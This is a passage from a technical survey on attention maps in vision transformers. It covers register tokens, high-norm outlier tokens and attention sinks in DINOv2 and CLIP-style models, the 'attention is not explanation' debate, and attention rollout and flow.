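Jiang and colleagues tested how much four registers contribute beyond what one could, using the released DINOv2-Large with four registers. They built a single synthetic register by taking, for each coordinate, the value furthest from zero among the four. They then compared what it added to the other tokens through attention with what the four registers had added together. The cosine similarity was 0.834, an angle of about 33 degrees, so one token can reproduce most of the registers' combined effect, but a noticeable part is missing.

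In DINOv2, most of the attention that the CLS token gives to registers goes to just one of them. Parodi and colleagues found that in the last layer of the Base model with four registers, the CLS token gave 25.6% of its attention to registers, including 23.5% to a single register. DINOv3-Base spreads this attention more evenly, with 30.6% going to all the registers and 15.4% to the largest recipient. Which register dominates seems to depend on chance in training, since it was the second in DINOv2-Small and the fourth in DINOv2-Base.

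Lappe and Giese found that in the large and giant versions of DINOv2, the CLS token attends more to the registers than to the patches. The usual attention map omits the registers, so even a clean map may not accurately show what the CLS token attends to.

### Where trained registers help, and where they fail

The table compares Darcet and colleagues' results without and with registers. The first three measures come from linear models trained on the frozen features. The last is object discovery on PASCAL VOC 2007 with LOST, the algorithm whose poor results on DINOv2 prompted the search for outliers.

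| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k segmentation overlap (%) | NYUd depth error | Object discovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Registers did little for classification and improved segmentation only slightly. The large improvements were all in object discovery, which makes sense given how LOST works. It links every pair of patches with positive similarity and takes the patch with the fewest links as the seed of an object. It then adds similar patches that also have few links and draws a box around the result. A box counts as correct if its Jaccard similarity with an annotated box exceeds 0.5. An outlier in the sky is unlike the ordinary patches around it, so it probably has few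 links and can become the seed. LOST has no training step, so it can't learn to ignore a few odd tokens as a trained linear model can.

Even with registers, DINOv2 did not catch up with its predecessor. The original DINO had scored 61.9 on the same dataset.

With registers, OpenCLIP got worse on all three object discovery datasets, by 1.7 to 3.1 points. Darcet and colleagues traced the lack of improvement to the features they had used. They ran LOST on the keys of DINOv2 but on the values of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. In OpenCLIP without registers, the maps made from keys and queries showed spots, but the map made from values did not. The matrix that produces the values had already filtered out the outliers, so registers had few artefacts left to remove.

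That explains why OpenCLIP did not gain, but not why it lost a few points. It also fits the idle-head account, under which outliers should have small value vectors.

### Adding a register to a finished model

Trained registers require training the whole model again. Jiang and colleagues avoid this with a *test-time register*. It is the same edit that moved outliers between patches, except that the activations go to an added token, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged:

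1. Add one token, a vector of zeros, to the input sequence.
2. Copy each register neuron's highest activation in the image to the added token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.
3. Run the rest of the network as usual and discard the added token at the end.

The long vector then forms in the added token, which also receives the attention that used to go to background patches. Initializing the token with zeros, a random vector or the mean of the patch tokens worked equally well, presumably because the large activations soon outweigh the initial values. A linear probe on the test-time register's output predicted the ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, matching a probe on an outlier token, compared with 83.1% for a trained register.

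Jiang and colleagues compared test-time registers with the released DINOv2-Large models, one trained without registers and one with four. Darcet and colleagues trained different models, so the baselines differ. For the last two columns, Jiang and colleagues used an attention map as an object mask. Mean IoU (intersection over union) is the Jaccard similarity, and pixel accuracy is the share of pixels the mask classifies correctly.

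| Model | Object discovery, VOC 2007 (%) | Segmentation with a linear model (%) | Attention map: mean IoU (%) | Attention map: pixel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 32.2 | 48.2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2, test-time register | 53.8 | 49.1 | 38.9 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 56.2 | 49.1 | 33.9 | 91.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 30.8 | 40.2 | 34.7 | 76.0 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 30.9 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 74.2 |

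In object discovery, the test-time register gave DINOv2 90% of the improvement that trained registers did. OpenCLIP again did not improve, even though Jiang and colleagues tried keys, queries and values from the last four layers and reported the best result. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% for the Base model and 76.4% for the Large one.

The method needs some tuning for each model. For DINOv2-Large, Jiang and colleagues doubled the norm threshold they had used for OpenCLIP-Base and edited more neurons. In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise this dependence on hand-picked settings and choose the layers automatically, by measuring how much more strongly each part of the network responds to a real input than to a random vector of the same length. They still fix the number of layers and neurons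 in advance, so some tuning remains.

### Clean maps and object masks

Trained registers lowered the mean IoU of DINOv2's attention maps from 38.3 to 33.9 but raised pixel accuracy from 87.6% to 91.4%. The two measures can move in opposite directions because correctly leaving a piece of sky unmarked raises pixel accuracy without affecting the object's IoU. The IoU figures must describe the object alone, because an average over object and background could never be less than half the pixel accuracy.

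If the scores came from a single 1,000-pixel image, the mask without registers would mark 77 object pixels correctly and make 124 errors, while the mask with trained registers would mark 44 correctly and make 86 errors. The second mask would miss 33 more object pixels but wrongly mark 71 fewer background pixels, whatever the object's size. The real scores are averages over thousands of images and could arise in other ways, but the simplest reading is that the maps with trained registers highlight less of both the object and the background.

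OpenCLIP shows the opposite trade-off, with higher IoU and slightly lower pixel accuracy. The test-time register barely changed either measure for DINOv2, although it visibly cleaned the maps.

Jiang and colleagues present the cleaner maps as more interpretable, but the scores only partly support this. Removing the spots improved the outline in OpenCLIP. In DINOv2, however, the model with trained registers had clean maps but the lowest IoU of the three versions. Part of that difference may be due to the model being trained separately rather than to the registers.

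### Artefacts that reach other models

Many systems feed an image encoder's patch tokens, including the outliers, into a second model. The question-answering model LLaVA-Llama-3-8B uses the Large version of CLIP as its encoder and projects the patch tokens into the input space of a language model, which processes them alongside the question. Jiang and colleagues mapped the language model's attention from the answer token to these image tokens, averaged over all layers and heads. The map had bright spots where the encoder had produced outliers. Someone looking only at the language model might think it had used those parts of the image to find the answer.

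Adding a test-time register to the encoder removed the long vectors before the projection. The language model never received the register itself, but its attention maps became cleaner. In one example, the cleaner map showed that the model had attended to the wrong place when asked about the man closest to the camera. The evidence that the maps became cleaner is pictures like this one, not a measured score.

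The language model's average score over eight benchmarks was 46.2 both with and without the register, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points. For these tasks, the model did not need the image-wide information in the outlier tokens, and having ordinary patch tokens in their place did not measurably improve its results.

Image generation seems more sensitive. In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied generators that first produce a grid of encoder features and then decode it into pixels. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). With SigLIP2-Base as the encoder, one test-time register lowered FID from 5.89 to 4.63. A larger SigLIP 2 model had two separate sources of outliers, so they had to apply the method twice.

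For DINOv2-Base, trained registers lowered FID from 4.16 to 3.95. This improvement is less convincing because another table in the same paper gives 4.11 for what appears to be the same setup with registers.

Wu and colleagues also excluded tokens with norms above 100 from the generator's training loss, and FID rose slightly, to 6.06. They conclude that the harm comes from lost local content, which ignoring a token cannot restore. But the threshold excluded only 0.1% of tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about damaged tokens with somewhat lower norms.

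### Other repairs

LaSt-ViT also removes high-norm tokens but has to be part of training. Several other methods start from a finished model.

Wang and colleagues fine-tune DINOv2 to remove its outliers. Their method, SINDER, finds the first layer that produces defective tokens and adjusts a few of its parameters to smooth the feature map. They change as little as possible to preserve the quality of the other features.

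*Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024) treats the spots as noise in the output. It approximates the final feature map $y$ of an image as

$$y \approx F + G + h(y)$$

where $F$ depends on the content of the image, $G$ is a pattern of artefacts tied to the patch grid, and $h$ is a correction for what the other two leave over. Fitting these parts separately for each image is slow.

In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) clean the features by averaging them over ten versions of an image, made by shifting it a whole number of patches or flipping it. They run every version through the frozen model and move the features back to their original positions before averaging. Outliers appear in different parts of the picture when the image shifts, so the average dilutes them. This takes less than 200 milliseconds per image and is roughly a hundred times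 faster than fitting the parts separately.

The averaged features serve as a training target for a copy of the model with 16 new registers. Training needs no labels and leaves most of the copy's weights frozen. It updates only the registers, the position embeddings, the layer that first encodes the patches and the last attention layer.

Chen and colleagues tested the result by labelling each patch of an image with the best-matching class name. For CLIP-B/16, average overlap over eight benchmarks rose to 41.9%, from 32.2% with the value vectors of the unmodified model. Adding the denoiser from *Denoising Vision Transformers* to the unmodified model instead lowered the score to 31.0%. On DINOv2, the denoiser did slightly better than self-distilled registers in a segmentation test on PASCAL VOC (85.4% against 84.9%, from a baseline of 84.1%). Chen and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's artefacts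 are more static than CLIP's, as the term $G$ requires. This is hard to reconcile with the crop experiment of Ro and colleagues, in which the outliers of DINOv2-Base moved even further than those of CLIP-B/16.

Chen and colleagues also report that the artefacts in CLIP and OpenCLIP usually have shorter vectors than their neighbours, whereas earlier work found long ones in OpenCLIP. The two findings may describe different vectors. Chen and colleagues mostly use the value vectors of the last attention layer as CLIP's features. If they also measured the norms there, short vectors would be expected for tokens that idle heads attend to.

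A simpler repair edits only the attention scores in the last layer. *Improving Image Clustering with Artifacts Attenuation via Inference-Time Attention Engineering* (2024) first identifies the artefact patches, then replaces the CLS token's score for each patch, in every head, with the lowest score the CLS token gives any token. The softmax runs afterwards, so the remaining tokens share the freed attention. In the earlier example with three background spots at 0.20 each, the object's share would rise from 17.2% to about 42.5%.

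This changes the image summary, whereas clipping the bright spots in a finished picture does not. Jiang and colleagues report that it improved the grouping of similar images. But the long vectors remain in the patch tokens, and the CLS token may already have collected their content in earlier layers.

### Which current encoders have registers

Meta has released DINOv2 both without registers and with four, so readers can't tell from the model's name alone whether its maps will have spots. The two versions are separate downloads, called "dinov2-small" and "dinov2-with-registers-small" in the study by Varma and colleagues. Baxevanakis and colleagues also used Small, Base and Large versions with four registers.

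*DINOv3* made registers a standard part of the design. Its largest model has four, and Parodi and colleagues measured attention to registers in the Small and Base versions too.

The released SigLIP 2 models have no register tokens, according to Wu and colleagues, who found much more severe outliers in them than in DINOv2. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues found no public OpenCLIP model with trained registers. To get a clean attention map from either family, a user has to add a register at test time or retrain part of the model.

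Even with registers, the cosine similarity between DINOv3's patch tokens and its CLS token rose as training continued, and segmentation got worse. Shi and colleagues used this similarity as the patch score in their Point-in-Box test, where registers brought no improvement either. DINOv3 addresses the problem separately, with an extra training objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the same model.

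## Whether a large attention weight means a large contribution

The brightest patch in an attention map can add almost nothing to the output, because an attention head multiplies each patch's weight by that patch's value vector, which can be close to zero. Measuring how much the bright patches contribute therefore requires the value vectors as well as the weights.

### Weighting attention by the value vectors

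Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a simple correction for language models. A value vector passes through one more matrix, the one that joins the heads, before it reaches the receiving token. Both steps are linear, so the output of one head for token $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the head, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the joining matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues measure a token's contribution by the length $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$ instead of by $a_{ij}$ alone. The table shows this measure for a head with three patches, using invented numbers.

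| Patch | Weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Contribution | Share of the summed contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4.5% |
| Dog | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 | 84.3% |
| Grass | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 11.2% |

For a layer with several heads, they add up the heads' vectors for the same token and then measure the length of the sum. A head with a large output therefore counts for more than one with a small output, whereas the usual attention map weights all heads equally.

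Earlier studies had found that BERT gives separator marks very large attention weights, but that changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and explained this by showing that separators contribute little when measured by vector length. The heads that attended to separators most tended to give them the shortest vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words.

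The correction also helped in a translation model. Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest contribution, then compared the pairs with reference alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. However, agreement with a reference alignment measures whether the pairs are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the model's computation.

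*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the value vectors within a head have similar lengths, except at the attention sink, which needs separate treatment. If the same is true of vision transformers, multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector would mainly change the bright spots and leave most of the map nearly as it was.

The length-based measure still leaves out direction. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in language models the sink's value vector points against the combined values of the other tokens. Suppose that along some direction the sink has a value of −1 and a weight of 0.8, while the other tokens each have a value of +4 and share the remaining 0.2. The sink adds −0.8 and the others add +0.8, so the head's output is zero. The length-based measure assigns 0.8 to each side even though they cancel. Giving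 the sink all the weight would change the output from 0 to −1, so more attention to the sink would produce a larger update.

### Idle tokens and broadcasting tokens

Attention weights alone can't show whether a bright background patch contributes little because its value vector is very short, or passes information to the tokens that attend to it. Bondarenko and colleagues found that value vectors at outliers were shorter than usual but not close to zero, which doesn't establish which of the two is happening.

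Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how to tell the two apart. Suppose a sink receives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of a head's weight and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. Then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector in the head. The cancelling example above sits exactly at this limit: with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\delta = 0$ and $V_{\max} = 4$, the sink's value can have a length of at most 1. If the sink took 99% of the weight, the limit would be 0.04. So when nearly all the attention goes to one token, a head can stay idle only if that token's value is nearly zero.

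A token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little. This happened in a one-head network trained to leave some tokens unchanged and alter others. The tokens to be left unchanged gave 99.29% of their attention to a special token, while the others gave it 1.22%. The special token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. Setting this vector to zero changed almost nothing, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector raised the error from 0.019 to 0.500. The same attention would therefore have produced a large update if the special token's value vector had not been close to zero. Because the task required some tokens to stay unchanged and supplied a special token for them to attend to, the result shows what attention can learn rather than what large models do.

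Fesser and colleagues compared the length of each sink's value vector with those of other tokens. They also measured the *stable rank* of each head's updates, which is close to one when every token receives a multiple of the same vector. The sinks in DINOv2-giant fell into two groups. In the early and middle layers, many had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, which suggests they were idle. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same vector to every token, which the researchers call *broadcasting*. OpenAI's large CLIP model had both groups too.

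In DINOv2-giant, the CLS token attracts the most attention in early layers, and patches do in later layers. Broadcasting is also concentrated in the deeper layers, so the background spots in a last-layer map of this model are more likely to be broadcasting than idle. This inference combines two separate trends, so it could fail for particular heads.

Visual sinks in systems that combine an image encoder with a language model seem more like the sinks that contribute little. *VisiPruner* (2025) found that image tokens with high attention in the language model had much smaller value vectors than other image tokens. In one example, removing these high-attention tokens freed 0.053 of the attention weight, of which sinks in the system prompt absorbed 0.051. The removed tokens seem to have served mainly as a place to put attention weight, which other tokens could also do.

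### A contribution that is the same for every image

A broadcasting sink does not necessarily send information about the image. Fesser and colleagues tested this by editing sinks in pretrained vision transformers and measuring the change in the final patch tokens. As expected, setting the values of idle sinks to zero changed the tokens little, while inserting an ordinary value or blocking attention to the sinks changed them much more. For broadcasting sinks, zeroing the value or blocking attention changed the tokens substantially, but swapping in the sink value from a different image changed them much less than inserting an ordinary value did.

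In the heads tested, most of what these sinks contributed was the same for every image. So besides contributing nothing or carrying image information, a sink token can act like a constant that the head adds to its output, and the network may depend on it heavily. A viewer who sees the bright patch and concludes that the model relied on that token could be right, but that wouldn't explain why the model classified this image as it did.

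This is consistent with the result for OpenCLIP-Base, which regained its full zero-shot accuracy when a constant key and value replaced the outliers. The outliers could still carry image information, because the swap had some effect and a small part of a vector can carry a lot of information. The test also tracked only the patch tokens, not the CLS token or the predicted label.

Training a network with a way to be idle has had mixed results. Fesser and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with and without gates that can shrink the heads' outputs. They counted a token as a sink when at least 90% of the tokens in a head gave it at least half of their attention. With gates, idle sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, which supports the idle-head explanation, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. They trained each version only once, so the exact figures may not replicate, but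 removing the need for idle sinks evidently doesn't guarantee less concentrated attention.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers debated attention weights more generally in 2019, mostly in simpler networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep one vector for each word. A single attention step takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the network predicts from that average. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

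They also measured the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and how much the output changed when they left the word out. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean that both rank the words in the same order. For newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. The two other measures generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

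They then kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the output, even when the original weights had singled out a few words. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that differed by nearly the maximum possible amount. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. There were exceptions, such as hospital records showing that the patient had diabetes. In these records, a few words seemed to determine the prediction, and changing the weights did change the output.

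Serrano and Smith (2019) were also sceptical in *Is Attention Interpretable?* Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) wrote the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with other importance measures but objected to the alternative weights. A network learns its attention weights together with the rest of the model, so weights that a researcher finds separately for each text don't belong to any trained model. A two-class classifier also reduces a 179-word review to one number, which many different averages could produce. The original weights may still be an explanation, even if they aren't the only possible one.

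Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the networks needed attention at all. With equal weights for every word, a network sorting news articles had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 with learned attention. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) For diabetes, the scores were 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned attention. If equal weights do as well as learned ones, finding another set that works isn't surprising, and they dropped the news tasks from their later experiments.

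To get alternative weights from a real model, they trained a complete second network, an adversary, to match the original's predictions while attending differently. It found alternatives, but less extreme ones. They then gave different sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and compared the resulting F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
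|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter, because they helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse in three of the four tasks. For anaemia they were just as good, which supports Jain and Wallace's argument for that task.

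Later work complicates both positions. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that an adversary trained to copy the original model's predictions must also copy its mistakes. This pushes the adversary towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention, which may partly explain why it fails to find extreme alternatives. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that such adversaries did not arrive at different weights when trained for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Interchangeable weights may occur mostly in tasks with very few possible answers.

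### What carries over to images

Jain and Wallace also tested networks in which each word's vector depended on that word alone. Attention agreed much better with gradients in these networks than in recurrent ones, with a correlation of about 0.65 instead of 0.37 for film reviews. They suspected that recurrent networks did worse because each vector already contains information from other words, while the heat map assigns its weight to a single word. Patch tokens in the last layer of a vision transformer have the same problem, because many layers have mixed information between them. This result is therefore probably the most useful one for vision transformers, although it got less attention in the dispute.

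In other respects, attention maps are less likely to reflect contributions in a vision transformer than in these text networks. The text networks have a single attention step, and all their information about the words passes through it. The usual attention map of a vision transformer covers one layer out of twelve or more, and the CLS token already holds information from earlier layers. However, a classifier with 1,000 classes leaves less room than one with two for different attention weights to produce the same prediction.

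In a rough counterpart to the equal-weights test, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a model that averaged the final patch tokens classified images about as well as one that used the CLS token. They trained the averaging model separately, and its earlier layers still used learned attention, so the result shows only that a good classifier doesn't need selective weights in the last step.

In the register-neuron experiments, Jiang and colleagues moved OpenCLIP's bright spots to an added token, and its zero-shot accuracy did not change. A different map over the patches was therefore compatible with the same performance, as Jain and Wallace would predict. But accuracy fell when they switched the register neurons off without providing a substitute. The location of the attention, which is all a heat map shows, was largely arbitrary, but accuracy depended on the attention having somewhere to land.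 Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that the existence of an alternative does not show that the original attention did nothing.

### Patches and registers in DINOv2

So far the question has been how much each patch contributes compared with other patches. It is also possible that all of them together contribute little, which would violate the patch integration assumption (that the image summary is a weighted average of patch features). Lappe and Giese tested this assumption on the four released sizes of DINOv2 with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. If we leave out the CLS token's own value and the residual connection, the last layer's output for the CLS token is a sum of two parts:

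$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{patches}} a_i v_i \; + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

The CLS token attends mainly to patches in the two smaller models and mainly to registers in the two larger ones. In the giant model, the share of its attention that goes to patches varies greatly between images, from most of it to almost none.

These are still only weights, and the registers could have short value vectors. Lappe and Giese therefore set the attention to one kind of token to zero and computed the output from the other kind alone. They compared this partial output $Y$ with the full output $X$ (one row per image, with the average over images subtracted) using *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA:

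$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the similarity between every pair of images according to $X$. CKA is 1 if both outputs give the same similarities, apart from overall scale. If each output were a single number per image, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers.

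In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the pattern almost perfectly. The match worsened as the models grew, and in the giant model the registers alone reproduced the pattern better than the patches alone. Lappe and Giese got the same result with photographs from COCO and ImageNet.

Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, with one example per ImageNet class, and then gave it the partial outputs. With only the patch part, it did poorly in the two larger models. They conclude that the information about the class doesn't come from the patch features. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a classifier trained on the full output could fail on the patch part merely because the registers' part was missing. A classifier trained on the patch part might be able to predict the class from it.

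The CKA result has a similar weakness if Lappe and Giese did not rescale the remaining weights after zeroing the others. An image whose CLS token gives the patches little attention would then have a patch-only output with a very small norm. Scaling every image's output by the same factor does not change CKA, but scaling them by different factors can, so part of the mismatch could reflect how much the patches contribute rather than what they contribute. Either way, the patches do not account for the full output, so an attention map over them cannot either.

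### An attention map at right angles to the output

For one image in the giant model with registers, Lappe and Giese compared the patch part with the whole output of the attention step. The cosine similarity was −0.0092, which means the two were almost exactly at right angles. The attention map for that image looks clean, with no spots on the background, but the sum of the patch features weighted by that map points in a direction unrelated to the output.

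A little algebra shows that more is going on than a weak contribution from the patches. Write $p$ for the patch part and $r$ for the register part. If $p$ is at right angles to the sum $p + r$, then

$$p \cdot (p + r) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \cdot r = -\lVert p \rVert^2$$

so the register part contains a component that exactly cancels the patch part. With $p = (1, 0)$ and $r = (-1, 3)$, for instance, the sum is $(0, 3)$, and nothing the patches added is left in it. This also requires the register part to be at least as long as the patch part. Weighting the map by value vectors wouldn't reveal any of this, because the lengths of the patch contributions are unaffected by the cancellation.

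Lappe and Giese say that not all images show such a large disconnect, so the figure is better treated as an illustration than as typical of the model. The CKA comparison is stronger evidence because it covers many images.

Registers may dominate the giant model's output even though Fesser and colleagues found that most register sinks in DINOv2-giant have short value vectors and only a smaller group broadcasts. Fesser and colleagues looked at sinks throughout the network, whereas Lappe and Giese looked at what one token receives in the last layer, and the broadcasting sinks occur mainly in deep layers. A few broadcasting heads could supply most of the output while many others contribute little.

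The two studies also differ on whether the contribution depends on the image. A register that sent the CLS token the same vector for every image would not affect CKA, because CKA subtracts the average across images. In the last layer of the giant model, the CLS token must therefore receive something from the registers that varies with the image, even if only in amount. Both results can be correct, because the swap experiments concerned certain heads and the patch tokens.

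### The residual connection in the giant model

Registers are not the only way around the patches, because the CLS token also keeps its earlier contents through the residual connection:

$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{patches}} a_i v_i \; + \; a_{\mathrm{CLS}}\, v_{\mathrm{CLS}} \; + \; o_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{\mathrm{prev}}$$

The last term, the residual, has no attention weight, so attention maps don't show it. Lappe and Giese compared its length with the patch part's in the original DINOv2 models. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but the residual was much longer in the giant model.

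Length can mislead here too, since a few huge coordinates can dominate it, but two other results agree with the comparison of lengths. First, the CLS token changes sharply at the last layer in the three smaller models, whereas in the giant model it approaches its final state gradually and is already very close to it one layer earlier. Second, the CKA between the patch part and the full output was low again in the larger models, which this time had no registers that could explain it.

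This matters for the bright spots because in the giant model without registers, the spots are patches, so the patch part includes their contributions. They receive a large share of the attention in the last layer, but the whole attention step makes only a small correction to a nearly finished summary. Removing the spots from the picture would make it easier to see which other patches took part in that correction. It wouldn't show where the rest of the summary came from, because a last-layer map doesn't cover the earlier layers, where the outlier tokens may well have supplied some of it.

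Lappe and Giese suspect that the largest models have more capacity than their training task needs, so these models can finish summarizing the image before the last layer and keep the summary in a few tokens. This is still a hypothesis, because they studied only four sizes of DINOv2 and looked mainly at the last layer. OpenCLIP, DeiT-III and other models might behave differently at the same size.

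In the small and base models, which many people use, registers do little to undermine the assumption that a large attention weight means a large contribution. An attention map of these models covers the tokens that determine most of what the last attention step adds to the CLS token. But the bright areas of the image may not determine it, because each patch token may contain information from elsewhere. Nobody in these studies measured whether the individual weights rank the patches correctly once their value vectors are included.

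Lappe and Giese recommend building future models without registers and adding the CLS token only at the end, so that it holds no information from earlier layers. The network would then need another way to keep global information out of the patch tokens, and they suggest training neighbouring patches to have similar representations, as SINDER does. They have not tested such a model. It might classify images less well because the summary would have to come from the patches, and earlier research links simple, nearly finished representations in the last layers to better performance.

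## Attention rollout and attention flow

The usual attention map covers only the last layer, so it misses information the CLS token received in earlier layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention back through all the layers to the input, using only the attention weights. *Attention rollout* multiplies the layers' attention matrices together, and *attention flow* treats the weights as the capacities of pipes.

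### Attention between mixtures

Abnar and Zuidema took up a problem that *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) had studied in BERT. In a deep layer, an attention weight links two vectors that each already mix many words, though people read it as a link between two words. Brunner and colleagues trained a model to map deep vectors back to the input and looked up the nearest word in the same sentence. This mostly recovered the right word, though less reliably in later layers. A word's own share of its vector shrank with depth but usually remained the largest single share.

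Abnar and Zuidema saw a related pattern in a small six-layer transformer, where attention weights became almost uniform above the third layer. They suggest that the deeper tokens may all carry similar information. It would then make little difference which of them the CLS token attends to, and the last layer's weights would be a poor guide to which inputs mattered.

Brunner and colleagues also showed that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. A head averages $n$ value vectors of length $D_h$, and if $n$ is larger than $D_h$, some of these vectors are combinations of others. Even if the new weights must stay positive and sum to one, they can vary in at least $n - D_h - 1$ independent directions. In ViT-Base, with 197 tokens and value vectors of length 64, that is at least 132 directions per head. The weights can change less when nearly all of a head's weight is on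 a sink, because the other weights are already close to zero.

Rollout and flow address the mixing but not this second problem. Brunner and colleagues' remedy, *effective attention*, subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. Abnar and Zuidema suggest using it in place of the raw weights. Flow would need some adjustment, because effective weights can be negative and the capacities in a flow network can't.

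### From one layer to all of them

Let $W$ be one layer's table of attention weights, averaged over heads, and let $V_\ell$ hold the token vectors that enter the layer, one per row. Abnar and Zuidema simplify the layer to its attention weights and its residual connection:

$$V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + W V_\ell = (W + I)\,V_\ell$$

Each row of $W$ sums to one, so each row of $W + I$ sums to two. Halving the matrix turns its rows back into proportions:

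$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

$A$ represents each token as keeping half of its previous content and taking the other half from the tokens it attends to. This equal split comes from the rescaling and was not measured in any network.

Rollout follows every path from an output token back to an input token. The share that travels along one path is the product of the entries of $A$ on the way, and the total is the sum over all paths. Matrix multiplication does this sum automatically:

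$$\tilde{A} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The map is the CLS token's row of $\tilde{A}$, excluding the token's entry for itself. In ViT-Base, about $10^{25}$ paths connect the final CLS token to any one input patch, and a product of 12 matrices accounts for all of them.

Flow uses the same matrices but treats each entry as a capacity. An input token's score is the most that can travel between it and the final CLS token if no connection exceeds its capacity and every token in between passes on exactly what it receives. A single path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity connection. Paths can share connections, so adding up their limits may overestimate the total, and an algorithm has to find the true maximum. The algorithm runs separately for each input token, so the scores don't have to sum to one.

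### What flow costs on an image

For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give a running time of $O(d\,n^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2 n^4)$ for flow. The network of attention weights has $d\,n^2$ connections, so the running time grows linearly with the number of connections for rollout and quadratically for flow.

With 197 tokens, $n^4$ is about 1.5 billion. Over 12 layers, the bounds are about 466,000 for rollout and 217 billion for flow. These figures describe how the work grows, not how many steps a program takes. The rollout bound also assumes that only the CLS row is needed. Multiplying the full tables in the ordinary way takes about 92 million steps, which is still very little. Flow quickly becomes impractical at finer resolutions. Using patches of 8 pixels instead of 16 raises the number of tokens to 785 and the flow bound by a factor of about 250.

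Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) left flow out of their experiments in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* for this reason. Rollout has therefore been tested much more on images than flow.

### The original tests on text

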